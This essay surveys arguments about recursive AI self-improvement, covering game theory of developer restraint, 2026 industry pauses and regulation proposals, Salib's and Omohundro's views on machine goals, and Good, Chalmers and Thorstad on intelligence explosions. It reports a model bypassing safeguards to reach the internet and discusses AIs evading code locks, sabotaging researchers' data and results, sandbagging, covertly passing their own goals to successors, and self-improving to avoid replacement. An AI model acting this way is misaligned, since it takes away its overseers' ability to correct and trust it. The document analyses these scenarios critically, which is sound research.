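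At *r* = 3/2, with risks that add up, going ahead hurts a player more than it helps, whatever the other player does. Conitzer thinks that most of the people he met at a recent AI safety event would put *r* much higher. If they are right, makers who believe the estimate have a reason to stop even without a treaty.

The last column is different because it covers the case where either every self-improvement process would end humanity or none would, and nobody knows which. A second process then adds no danger. A player should abstain if it expects the other to abstain, but go ahead if it expects the other to go ahead, since the risk is there anyway and the benefit is still worth having. This gives two equilibria, situations in which neither player can gain by switching alone. Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt, after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, and one who tries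 alone goes hungry.

Conitzer prefers the example of two neighbours who rent the halves of a building that may be extremely flammable. Both like candles. Either would give them up if they lived there alone, but doing so doesn't help if the other is going to light some anyway. He finds it crazy that anyone would end up in this position, and his best explanation is habit. The neighbours had always burned tiny candles, and then one day the shops had only large ones. AI developers are similarly used to everyone pushing ahead with less ambitious methods.

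In the Stag Hunt, whether makers must let their machines improve themselves depends on what they expect of each other. Let *q* be the chance that the other player abstains. Going ahead yields 1 − *r* in any case, while abstaining yields −*r*(1 − *q*) on average, so abstaining is better if *q* is greater than 1/*r*. The more dangerous makers believe self-improvement to be, the less they have to trust each other in order to hold back. At *r* = 3/2, abstaining is better only if *q* is above two-thirds, while at *r* = 10 anything above 10 per cent is enough.

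Conitzer suspects that the truth lies between his two assumptions. If a second process adds a fraction *s* of the damage done by the first, going ahead is still the best reply to a player who goes ahead as long as *s* times *r* is below 1. At *r* = 3/2, this holds if the second process adds less than two-thirds of the original damage. The excuse that somebody else will do it anyway is therefore sometimes correct, but only if the dangers overlap substantially.

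The two players may also disagree about *r*. Suppose an optimist believes it is 1/4, a pessimist believes it is 3/2, and the risks don't add up. The optimist goes ahead either way. By the pessimist's estimate, joining in then loses 1/2 and abstaining loses 3/2, so the pessimist joins in. One confident maker is enough to lead a frightened one to join in, which is perhaps the best argument for the missing premise that makers will permit self-improvement. If the risks do add up, the pessimist abstains, but the optimist still goes ahead.

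### What counts as permission?

Conitzer's players choose whether to press a button, but real makers may never face such a clear choice. Ord, for instance, uses "recursive self-improvement" for everything from people doing almost all the work of building the next AI system to an AI system doing all of it. By that definition, makers have been letting their machines improve themselves for some time.

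In October 2026 Conitzer joined a working group at an event run by FAR.AI, an AI safety non-profit. The group was supposed to list the conditions under which it would make sense to go ahead with AI self-improvement. One person could not imagine any reasonable list and declined to take part. The rest found that they first had to agree on what "self-improvement" meant. Conitzer thinks it is already happening if the term covers an AI system that speeds up some steps while people do others. If people only supply hardware and approve each step, they may lose track of what they are approving and carry on because the AI argues that it is safe.

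The group listed conditions ranging from fixing weaknesses in computer security to making sure the resulting AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer says the conditions varied so widely because the members had different outcomes in mind. Some imagined a much stronger version of today's AI, others machines that run factories of robots, and others machines whose thinking people could no longer follow.

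Makers might therefore let their machines improve themselves through a series of small conveniences, without ever deciding to, much as the quarians did by adding more geth to the network. Conitzer suggests in a footnote that people could make the choice deliberately by defining a red line, a clear description of what no maker may do.

For now, only a few organisations can let a machine improve itself in a way that would worry Shepard, so such a limit would not have to bind everyone with a computer. Conitzer asked a commercial AI system to train the largest language model it could from scratch, and it did so after a single prompt. The result was poor because ordinary users get very little computing power, and a model's capability depends heavily on its size. Having so few organisations involved makes agreement easier to reach, unless better algorithms reduce the computing power needed.

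### What developers are doing

Several makers are openly trying to build machines that improve themselves. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Conitzer lists four start-ups in the field: Recursive, Ricursive Intelligence, Mirendil and Discovery Loop. Recursive promises "safe, self-improving superintelligence" on its website. Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that both companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence".

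Some outsiders think the companies are exaggerating. Scientific American quotes Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, who complains that the big companies are all joining a "hype train". He may be right about how far the technology has come, but that would barely affect the seventh premise, that makers will grant permission. The premise concerns what makers are willing to do, and they can be willing to try something that turns out not to work.

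The same companies have also held back. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026, after one of its models bypassed safeguards to reach the internet. It reports that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". On 30 November Anthropic put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also decided that for 14 days after training a model that advances the state of the art, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable.

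Amodei's language changed over the year. In January, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), he described humanity's passage to very powerful AI as "both turbulent and inevitable", which is close to the Catalyst's vocabulary. In his September essay he wrote that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry and that companies should pursue it "very carefully, if at all". That essay's title includes the name of an open letter from July, *Pacing the Frontier*, which he links to. By pacing he means giving companies enough time to align and safeguard their models and letting outside evaluators check the work, rather than halting development.

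He set out a possible law two months later. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but he wants speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds its successor without human involvement. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he proposes an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help develop later ones, with an exception for safety work. A qualified government agency could extend the wait. He would also let regulators block training or deployment above certain capability levels if safety had not improved to match, though he doesn't propose figures for those levels.

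Anthropic's own waiting period is less than a quarter as long as the one Amodei would impose on everybody, and he presents it as an experiment rather than a lasting commitment. A maker in a Prisoner's Dilemma would behave like this, asking for a strict rule for everyone but accepting only a mild one when acting alone. So would a company that wanted to look careful without giving up much. But Amodei and OpenAI both ask for common rules, which would change the makers' incentives. Portfolio's *Állami szabályozást és közös védőkorlátokat sürgetnek a vezető AI-cégek* (2026) reports Amodei's view that only a law can make companies comply generally, since a single company can undo voluntary promises. Altman and Brockman want shared standards so that the more cautious developers don't fall behind.

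Amodei's requirement that independent evaluators work inside the companies, with access much like an employee's, also makes sense in a Stag Hunt. If evaluators can confirm that a rival is holding back, *q* rises, and abstaining becomes the better choice.

The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei conflates two objections to a pause, that it might be infeasible because rivals would not join and that it might be undesirable even if they did. He wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. Anyone's answer to this question shows which column of Conitzer's table they think the makers are in. It is the first, where going ahead is good for both, if they would refuse even a universal pause, and one of the others if they would accept it.

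Amodei could answer that *r* isn't a fixed number. He argues that the risk of disaster depends on how carefully people build AI, and rejects the comparison to rolling dice. If a year of safety work brought *r* down from 3/4 to 1/4, both players would do best to wait a year and then go ahead, although each would still be tempted to start early. The argument for pacing depends on the year having that effect. thezvi finds no explanation in the essay of why Amodei believes Anthropic can build AI safely, or why he expects the company to notice if it couldn't.

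### Proposals for limits from outside

Ord gives several reasons not to pursue self-improvement at all. It would probably speed up AI capabilities more than it would speed up safety research or public deliberation. A single system with the wrong aims could corrupt all its successors. Larger jumps between models would take away the chance to learn from moderately powerful systems before much more powerful ones arrived. Self-improvement would also widen the gap between the leading developer and a rival a few months behind. This last effect discourages restraint, because each maker has more to lose by waiting when the leader gains more.

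The restrictions he lists include careful monitoring, meaningful human control, monthly speed limits on capability, enforced pauses at set levels, and bans on certain methods. Campaigners called for such limits in September 2026. During the United Nations General Assembly, AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), issued with two other organisations, urged governments to limit recursive self-improvement and referred to an earlier appeal for red lines on AI. Several heads of state then published a joint call for control of the most advanced models. Mark Brakel's *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement* (2026) gave the response of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks.

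### Why the US government won't slow down

The US government, which has the most influence over these companies, has rejected a slowdown. Two days after Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk called for a slower pace, President Trump told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, explains that he sees leadership in AI as central to the rivalry with China and minimal regulation as the way to keep it.

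This reasoning adds an extra loss for whoever falls behind, which Conitzer's payoffs leave out. Suppose a player who abstains while the other goes ahead loses a further amount *d*, such as military security. In the third column, abstaining was the right choice whatever the rival did, but if *d* exceeds 1/2, going ahead becomes the better reply to a rival who goes ahead. Abstaining together still gives both players zero, which is better than any other result in that column. So a government that fears falling behind and believes the danger is that great has a strong reason to seek an agreement with its rival. Refusing to slow down under any circumstances makes sense only if the government thinks that the danger is small, that the rival would cheat, or that winning is worth the danger. Amodei, who also wants to stay ahead of China, argues that the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable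 precautions.

The administration's position has shifted only a little since then. On 3 December officials met companies that had signed its voluntary accord on AI, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists their commitments, including an external auditor by the end of 2026 and minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January 2027. These measures might help an auditor notice a model doing something it shouldn't, but none limits the use of AI to build more capable AI.

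Congress may move further. The Democrats won majorities in both houses in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote. It is unclear what the new majority will do, and some incoming committee leaders are already lobbying against a special panel on AI to protect their own committees' powers.

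## Would a machine choose to improve itself?

Even if makers let their machines improve themselves, whether out of hope, fear of a rival or inattention, the argument still depends on its eighth premise, that the machines will choose to do so. Most writers on the dangers of AI assume that they will.

### The standard case

Omohundro (2008), a computer scientist, points out that an intelligent system can change its own software and hardware as well as the world around it. A single change that made a chess program search faster would improve its play in every later game. He concludes that almost all AI systems will have a drive to improve themselves, even if nobody programs it, because the drive follows from having a goal and being able to plan.

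The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalized this kind of reasoning into the thesis of instrumental convergence in a paper on the motives of superintelligent machines (Bostrom, 2012). *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page that accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), reaches the same conclusion as Omohundro: "If AIs can improve themselves, they probably will." According to the page, today's systems can't remake themselves at will because they understand their own workings no better than people understand their neurons, but this is likely to change.

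Omohundro doubts that makers could prevent a machine from improving itself. In *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a talk, he argues that a machine locked out of its own code can build a second program to do what the lock forbids. If the makers instead give it a revulsion to changing itself, it will treat the revulsion as another obstacle. If he is right, the Catalyst's phrase "must be allowed to evolve" overstates the makers' control, since a capable enough machine will improve itself without their permission.

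The draft paper *Instrumental Convergence?* disputes the standard case. It imagines an agent, Sia, with randomly chosen desires, and argues that we should not think her more likely than not to choose to enhance her own mind, though it does find some weaker biases in what a rational agent would choose. One objection is that a better mind is useful mainly for what it lets an agent do later, so a model can test the standard case only if it includes those later choices. Developers also don't pick goals at random. They want machines that can finish long, difficult jobs, and greater ability plainly helps with those.

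### Changing without wanting something else

Omohundro warns that while a change that makes a machine faster will help it forever, a change that subtly alters its goals will also last forever. His example is an agent that loves books and picks up, through a mutation or malicious suggestion, the goal of burning them. Judged by its original goals, this is about the worst thing that could happen to it. A summary of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), published by the think tank IEET, lists keeping one's goals intact among the first of his convergent means. The same reasoning therefore gives a machine two aims, to become more capable and to keep its goals, and these can conflict.

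Omohundro expects machines to think hard before they change anything, so that they can improve themselves and still keep their goals. A machine would study itself and write its goals down as a utility function, a formula that scores every possible outcome. It could then copy the formula into each new version of itself.

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, thinks that this won't work for machines like today's. Salib first posted his argument in May 2023, and the legal publication Lawfare issued it a year later as *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024). He accepts the usual reasons for fearing advanced AI, which are the difficulty of alignment, the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence. None of these reasons mentions who builds the more capable machine. If they give people cause to fear a superior AI, they give an AI cause to fear one too, including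 one that it has made itself. (When Salib writes of an AI's fears, he means only that it would act as if it had them.)

The machine therefore faces an alignment problem of its own, successor alignment: it has to make a more capable successor share its goals.

### The paper-clip AI tries to improve itself

Salib illustrates the problem using Bostrom's best-known example, in which a factory owner tells an AI to make as many paper clips as possible and it strips the planet for metal. Suppose this AI wants more steel and builds a more powerful AI to collect it. The steel AI starts dismantling the hardware the paper-clip AI runs on. The paper-clip AI tries to disable it, but the steel AI has worked out that it will collect more steel if it survives, so it destroys its creator.

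An AI and its successor can still conflict if they have the same goal, because a goal can refer to its owner, as when two runners each want to win the same race. Trainers will usually reward an AI only for what it does itself, since rewarding it whenever anyone makes a paper clip would teach it very little. A successor with a copy of the resulting goal will want to make the paper clips itself, and the original will be in its way.

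The original could avoid this problem by giving both machines a shared score, so that a paper clip made by either counts for both. Or it could retrain itself, so that it has no second machine to compete with. Salib's objection to both plans is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a machine learns to pursue something that merely coincided with reward during training. In one experiment he describes, an AI learned to open chests with keys where chests always outnumbered keys. Researchers then moved it to a setting with twice as many keys as chests. It collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless.

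The paper-clip AI might therefore not care about paper clips. If its training rewarded it for bending metal into the right shape, it may have come to care about bending. A more inventive successor might discover that casting is quicker and come to care about casting. The shared score would go up, but the original would still regard the result as a catastrophe because the metal would be cast instead of bent.

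The machine can't simply copy its love of bending into its successor, because it doesn't know where that goal is stored. Programmers wrote the score as a piece of code, but training spreads the learned goals across billions of numbers that nobody can yet read. Salib and Omohundro disagree mainly about this. Omohundro's machine writes down its goals before it changes, while Salib's would first have to solve one of the hardest problems in AI research to find out what its goals are.

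People have objected that a machine which modifies itself step by step isn't creating a successor. Salib, posting as petersalib on the AI Alignment Forum, answers that the danger is the same, since the resulting machine may have different goals either way. A machine whose goals had changed would also not want to change back, because it would judge the idea by its new goals, so keeping a backup of the old version is less of a safeguard than it sounds.

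Two plans avoid training. The AI could make millions of exact copies of itself, but if each copy wants to maximise the metal that *it* bends, the AI has created millions of rivals. Even copies with a common aim might drift as a group, as companies and governments do. Or the AI could run on faster hardware. Salib concedes that this is fairly low-risk, but he says the AI might need to build a chip factory, which people could notice. Speed might also change the AI's priorities. A human brain copied into a very fast computer would experience the outside world as extremely slow, and would probably stop wanting what the original person wanted.

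These last replies are much weaker than the earlier ones. A machine doesn't have to build a chip factory if its makers are eager to buy it better chips. It could make copies that work on one task for an hour and then delete themselves, which leaves little time for rivalry. It could also write better software tools or train small programs to do narrow jobs. People make similar improvements all the time, such as using a calculator, without fearing that they will become different people. Salib's argument applies to changes that affect whatever produces the machine's goals. If a machine can far exceed human ability without such changes, it may never need to risk them.

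### An earlier model

Salib found only one earlier academic paper that formally analysed whether AIs would have an incentive to improve themselves. In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2017), the economist Joshua Gans models a "jungle" economy, in which anyone can take everything from anyone weaker. A paper-clip AI starts out with no strength. Gans assumes that it can improve only by switching on other, specialised AIs, and that gaining power requires one that specialises in it.

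Under these assumptions, the paper-clip AI will never switch on a power-seeking AI. Such an AI would soon be the stronger of the two and would use everything it had to get stronger, so the paper-clip AI would make no paper clips. It will switch on a research AI, such as one that looks for ways to turn wood into suitable metal, because that AI can't take anything by force. The research AI won't switch on a power-seeking AI either, for the same reason. The paper-clip AI therefore keeps getting more skilful but stays harmless, and has to buy what it needs.

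Gans's machines do improve themselves, but they avoid one kind of improvement. His argument depends heavily on separating research from power, which seems difficult because a machine that invents a new explosive has increased somebody's power even if it never uses the explosive.

Gans raises two objections to his own argument. The first is that the paper-clip AI might instruct a power-seeking AI to hand over its gains and then stop. He replies that the power-seeking AI could never be certain that nobody would need it again, so it would keep accumulating power just in case. He worries more about the second, that a single AI might be able to grow more powerful while binding its later self to its present goals, which would make a takeover possible again. He says his paper, published in a journal only in 2026, can't settle whether an AI could do this. The paper therefore offers a list of conditions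 for safety more than a reassurance. In *AI and the paperclip problem*, a VoxEU column for economists, he says the greater risk is that a person deliberately builds an AI whose goal is power.

### When the risk is worth taking

Salib concludes that the paper-clip AI had better not create its successor at all. But the danger justifies refusing only if it outweighs what the machine stands to gain.

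Suppose a machine, judging by its own goals, assigns a value of 1 to staying as it is. An improved version would have a probability *k* of keeping those goals. If it kept them, it would achieve *G* times as much, and otherwise it would achieve nothing of value. Improving is then the better choice if *k* times *G* is more than 1. For a modest upgrade with *G* = 1.2, the machine should hold back unless it is more than about 83 per cent sure of keeping its goals. If *G* = 10, it should go ahead at anything over 10 per cent. People who expect superintelligence to be enormously powerful are assuming a very large *G*, and on that assumption even a machine that thinks it would probably lose its goals might take the risk.

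The machine may also have less to lose than this suggests. Salib notes that people stop running old models once they have better ones. Suppose there is a chance *d* that the machine's makers will replace it with one that has other goals, and that improving itself would prevent this. Staying unchanged is then worth only 1 − *d*, so the machine should improve itself if *k* is greater than (1 − *d*)/*G*. With the modest upgrade and a 90 per cent chance of replacement, the threshold falls from 83 per cent to about 8 per cent. The machine is then much like the pessimist in Conitzer's game, who starts a dangerous process because somebody else will start one anyway.

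This doesn't apply to a machine that mainly wanted its makers' projects to succeed. It would welcome a better replacement and wouldn't need to gamble.

### Which ability comes first?

Salib's argument works only for a machine that can see the danger but can't yet remove it. The outcome therefore depends on the order in which AI acquires three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk of doing so, and aligning its successors. The table gives Salib's first estimate of how dangerous each of the six possible orders would be for people.

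| Order in which the abilities appear | What the machine does | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement, risk recognition, alignment | Improves itself for a while, then pauses until it has solved alignment | Moderate |
| Self-improvement, alignment, risk recognition | Improves itself at once, as far as possible | High |
| Risk recognition, self-improvement, alignment | Waits until it has the other two abilities | Low |
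| Risk recognition, alignment, self-improvement | Waits until it has the other two abilities | Low |
| Alignment, risk recognition, self-improvement | Improves itself as far as possible once it can | High |
| Alignment, self-improvement, risk recognition | Improves itself as far as possible once it can | High |

He expects easier abilities to come before harder ones, and he thinks recognising the risk is the easiest. A machine only has to understand that it has goals and that a better machine might have different ones. To improve itself on purpose, it must also be an expert in machine learning. Alignment should come last, because aligned machines are a rare kind of capable machine, and anyone looking for one will probably find many unaligned ones first. Human abilities seem to follow this order. Almost anyone can understand the risk as *Terminator 2* presents it, few can advance AI research,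 and nobody has solved alignment.

So he considers "risk recognition, self-improvement, alignment" by far the most likely order. He then asks what would have to be true for the other orders to be likely, and finds most of those scenarios fairly safe. People can already improve AI, so if alignment were easier than that, they should solve it soon. If alignment were easier even than recognising the risk, machines would become aligned without anyone trying, perhaps because intelligent minds discover the same moral truths. The exception is "self-improvement, risk recognition, alignment", which he still rates as moderately or highly dangerous.

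This reassurance assumes that alignment is the same problem for people and machines, but it may not be. People have to get their own tangled and partly contradictory values into a machine, while a machine only has to pass on whatever goal it has. A simple goal, such as calculating the digits of pi, may be much easier to pass on, so machines could solve their version of the problem while people were still stuck on theirs. Caution would also be distributed the wrong way round, because a machine with a simple, alien goal would have less reason to hesitate than one with something like humane values.

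Salib has a partial answer, because goals that emerge from training are unlikely to be simple or easy to read, even when the task is simple. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that a machine with such goals might design a new one that is much easier to understand. But to do that safely, it would have to transfer its own obscure goals to the new design, so it would face that difficult step at least once.

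A machine also might not mind having its goals changed. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes machines with a jumble of conflicting drives, and such a machine might on reflection want to be rid of some of them. Drug addiction changes what people want, often without their ever having decided to change. If there are many machines, the ones that don't worry about their goals changing will be the first to improve themselves.

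### Refusing together

Salib uses the order he favours to predict that progress will level off for a time when AI reaches roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way". Machines and people would then both be trying to solve alignment, at about the same level of ability, and people would have a fair chance of solving it first.

One machine's caution would not be enough, because another might improve itself and overtake it. Salib thinks AIs could escape such an arms race more easily than people can. They might show each other their code so that each could check what the other would do, and exact copies could predict one another by examining themselves. Like Conitzer, he suspects the race may be a Stag Hunt, which he thinks may be somewhat easier to resolve than a Prisoner's Dilemma. The first AIs able to improve themselves would also be very few, and the very first would have no others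 to negotiate with.

People could still build the superior machine without the AIs' help, so Salib suggests that the AIs might also stop people, by corrupting researchers' data, putting bugs in their code, damaging their hardware or faking results to lead them into unproductive research. He presents this as a way AI might save humanity from itself.

This scenario is also a fight between makers and machines. The machines have not surpassed their makers, and they attack their makers' work because they do not want anyone to surpass them. Even if this benefited humanity, the makers would have lost the ability to correct their machines. A machine that can secretly stop all progress in AI might also be able to seize considerable power without improving further, so its reluctance to build a successor doesn't make it safe.

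### Nobody has to ask the machine

So far, developers, not AIs, have decided when to build the next model. By 2026 they were using each generation of systems such as Claude and ChatGPT to help build the next. Anthropic's decision to keep a new model out of this research for 14 days implies that new models normally take part. The model writes code and runs experiments when somebody asks it to, so it can help build a successor without wanting one.

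This doesn't refute Salib, whose prediction is about machines that pursue their own goals and can act on their reluctance. It isn't clear that current models do either. In a footnote he sets aside tools that people use to improve AI, and calls attempts to build them a serious danger. But his prediction now depends mostly on the proviso about AIs having their way. Without it, he would have predicted that progress slows as machines come to understand the risk, whereas by the autumn of 2026 Amodei was asking for speed limits.

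One piece of Salib's evidence also looks weaker now. He observed that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, could readily explain why an AI should fear a more capable AI. Later models have nonetheless helped to build their successors, so being able to explain the danger evidently doesn't make a machine refuse. These models may have no goals they would mind losing, or their training may have made them cooperative. If training is the reason, developers have a commercial reason to keep them cooperative, since a model that declined to do AI research would be worth much less to them.

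The self-improvement argument therefore doesn't need a machine that wants to improve itself, as long as its makers want to improve it. The machine's own preferences will matter more if developers hand over the whole job and no longer check each step. A model that was designing its successor and had come to share the paper-clip AI's worries could deliberately work slowly. It could also try to pass its own goals on to the successor instead of the ones its makers had asked for. The makers might mistake either for ordinary research that hadn't worked out.

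## Would self-improving machines surpass their makers, and how fast?

If makers build machines that improve themselves, whether or not the machines want to, those machines could keep improving forever without surpassing their makers. This contradicts the argument's fourth premise, that such machines surpass their makers "by definition". For example, a machine might start with 80 per cent of its makers' ability to design machines. If its first redesign made it 10 per cent better, the next 5 per cent, the next 2.5 per cent, and so on, with each gain half the one before, it would never exceed about 97 per cent of its makers' ability.

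A machine can also overtake its makers in only some abilities, as the pocket calculator did. Ord points out that much of the recent progress in AI comes from training on tasks whose results a computer can check, and that performance may level off on tasks that lack such a check. A machine trained this way might become better than any mathematician at proving theorems and still be a poor judge of whether a treaty will hold.

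Successive machines can even get worse. The mathematician John von Neumann, who studied self-reproducing machines in the late 1940s, thought that every machine below a certain level of complexity builds something simpler than itself, while machines above that level can build more complex ones, a process that may become explosive. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) look for a similar threshold in language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. They also describe "model collapse", a gradual loss of variety in models that learn from the output of earlier models.

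So the fourth premise needs an argument, and people were making one long before *Mass Effect*.

### From a better designer to an explosion

The classic version comes from I. J. Good, who had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's code-breaking team during the Second World War. Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a paper that many writers date to 1965, reasons as follows:

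1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of these activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good concludes that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People often quote the conclusion without the proviso, which covers most of what the Catalyst worries about. The four steps don't establish whether the machine will be docile. Good wanted the machine built soon, and his paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on it.

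I. J. Good starts with a machine that is superior to its makers by definition, but the definition can't show that anybody will build one. He thought designers would first have to understand more about the human brain, human thought, or both.

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) expects people to build AI as intelligent as an average human "before long", by which he means within centuries. Within decades of that, he expects AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and within further decades, AI as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. Each prediction holds only if nothing prevents it, such as a disaster, a ban, or a lack of interest in going further.

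For the first prediction, Chalmers points out that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have some, should be able to produce it faster. For the second, he argues that engineers can usually extend the methods they use. Having children is an exception, because it produces human-level intelligence but parents can't adjust the method to get a genius. Programmers can nearly always improve a program, and researchers can train a learning system for longer or with a better algorithm.

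The third prediction relies on Good's argument, with one step made explicit. A machine that is better at design than any person can design something more intelligent than any machine people could design. Since people designed this machine, it can design something more intelligent than itself. This argument covers one round of improvement. To show that the process continues, Chalmers needs what he calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He regards it as the most crucial assumption in the argument.

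The thesis doesn't have to hold forever. If each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, intelligence increases a hundredfold in 49 generations. That takes about four years with a new generation every month, or half a century with one every year.

Chalmers also shows that the argument doesn't need a single quantity called intelligence. It works if one ability, such as programming, helps machines build better programmers, and other abilities that matter to people rise with it. How closely they would rise together is an open question. He allows that machines might become ever better programmers without getting better at science, waging war or making peace, in which case they would surpass their makers at programming without being much of a threat to them.

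Chalmers considers motivation the most likely obstacle. People may decide not to build more intelligent machines, and the machines may decide not to build successors. Salib later made the second argument in predicting a plateau.

### Would the gains run out?

Chalmers himself gives the shrinking gains of 10, 5 and 2.5 per cent as an example of how the proportionality thesis could fail. He thinks the opposite is more likely, because even a small gain in ability could lead to major breakthroughs. As evidence, he says that the difference in ability between Turing and an average person is relatively small, yet Turing's work led to the computer.

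In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that this evidence is much too thin. It is a single case from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Using it as evidence also confuses intelligence with skill at designing computers. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, but they didn't design computers.

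Thorstad disputes the claim that machine intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate until it exceeds human intelligence by orders of magnitude. He thinks a claim this unusual needs unusually good evidence, and he uses population growth to show how extrapolating from fast growth can mislead. The world's population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A famous model published in 1960 extrapolated the acceleration to an infinite population by 2026. Demographers now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion.

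Thorstad expects ideas for improving AI to become harder to find, as they have in other fields. In the 1950s, an inflation-adjusted billion dollars of research yielded more than forty drugs that American regulators approved. By the 2000s, the same amount yielded less than one. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the slow fish are caught first. A better angler still has to catch the faster fish that are left, so replacing human researchers with machines would not remove the problem.

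Bottlenecks could also slow self-improvement. If machines could do nine-tenths of the work instantly but the remaining tenth took as long as before, the whole job would be only ten times faster. New chip factories, for example, need mines, construction crews and power stations, which are unlikely to all become thousands of times faster at once. But Ord calculates that a tenfold speedup would still fit a decade of AI progress at the human pace into each year, and he considers that dangerous even if the shape of the growth curve never changes.

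Thorstad also points to physical limits, noting that the best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. Chalmers had already accepted that physics must stop the process somewhere, but he saw little reason to think human brains are close to that limit. It would be a strange coincidence if evolution had recently reached it. Physical limits therefore bear more on how far machines could surpass people than on whether they could.

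Thorstad's most interesting objection is that computing power may be a poor guide to intelligence. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein structure prediction, exponential growth in computing power produced only linear gains in performance.

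Ord's discussion of measurement weakens this objection, at least for games. Chess ratings are logarithmic. Every gain of 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a fixed opponent by ten, so if a program's rating rises at a constant rate, its odds rise exponentially. Both descriptions are correct, and it isn't obvious whether ratings or odds measure intelligence. But this gives little support to predictions of an explosion, because a scale on which progress looks explosive may not measure anything that determines who controls the world.

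Thorstad also criticises Bostrom's model, in which a machine's rate of improvement is the effort put into improving it divided by its "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement. Bostrom supposes that capability could double every 18 months on roughly constant effort, as it seemed to under Moore's law. This would mean that resistance falls as machines get better. If the machines then add their own growing effort, capability rises towards infinity in a finite time. But keeping Moore's law going took ever more researchers, which suggests that resistance has been increasing.

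Thorstad's objections are strong against a sudden leap to almost unlimited intelligence but much weaker against the fourth premise, because the Catalyst never says that the machines surpass their makers quickly or by a wide margin. Thorstad is willing to grant, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human intelligence. Slow progress from that level would still take them past human intelligence eventually, unless it levelled off first.

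### More researchers against harder ideas

Whether growth speeds up or slows down depends on two effects that work against each other. A more capable AI provides more research, but the remaining discoveries get harder. Economists and AI researchers often combine the two in one equation:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here *A* is the AI's capability, dA/dt is its rate of increase, and *k* is a constant that sets the pace. The exponent *r* determines how strongly capability feeds back into progress. If *r* is 1, an AI that is twice as capable improves twice as fast, so every doubling takes equally long and growth is exponential. If *r* is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. If *r* is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period. On a graph, the curve then approaches a vertical line (an asymptote),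 which mathematicians call a singularity.

Ord shows how recent models derive *r* from a 1995 theory of economic growth by Charles Jones, in which

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

*L* is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each one is. The exponent λ (lambda) is at most 1, and is lower when researchers duplicate more of each other's work or hinder each other more. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. These models use *A* for the efficiency with which AI turns computing power into research.

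If AI does all the research, the number of researchers is computing power multiplied by that efficiency, or *C* × *A*. Substituting this for *L* adds another factor, *A* raised to the power λ. With computing power held constant, the equation takes the simple form above, with *r* = 1 + λ − β. Growth therefore accelerates towards a singularity whenever λ is greater than β, meaning that the benefit of extra researchers outweighs the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

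Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4. Then *r* = 1 + 0.6 − 0.4 = 1.2. When the AI's efficiency doubles, progress becomes about 2.3 times as fast (2^1.2). The next doubling requires twice as much progress, so it takes about 87 per cent as long as the previous one. If λ is 0.4 and β is 0.6, *r* is 0.8. Progress then becomes about 1.74 times as fast, and the next doubling takes about 15 per cent longer than the previous one.

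The table shows how long it takes to reach various levels if the first doubling takes one year.

| Level reached | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 doublings (32 times the start) | 3.9 years | 5 years | 6.7 years |
| 10 doublings (about 1,000 times) | 5.8 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| 20 doublings (about 1 million times) | 7.2 years | 20 years | 101 years |
| Infinity | 7.7 years | Never | Never |

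In the equation, β represents Thorstad's point about fishing, that ideas get harder to find. This implies only that β is above zero, which isn't enough to prevent an explosion. To rule one out on these grounds, he would have to show that β is at least as large as λ.

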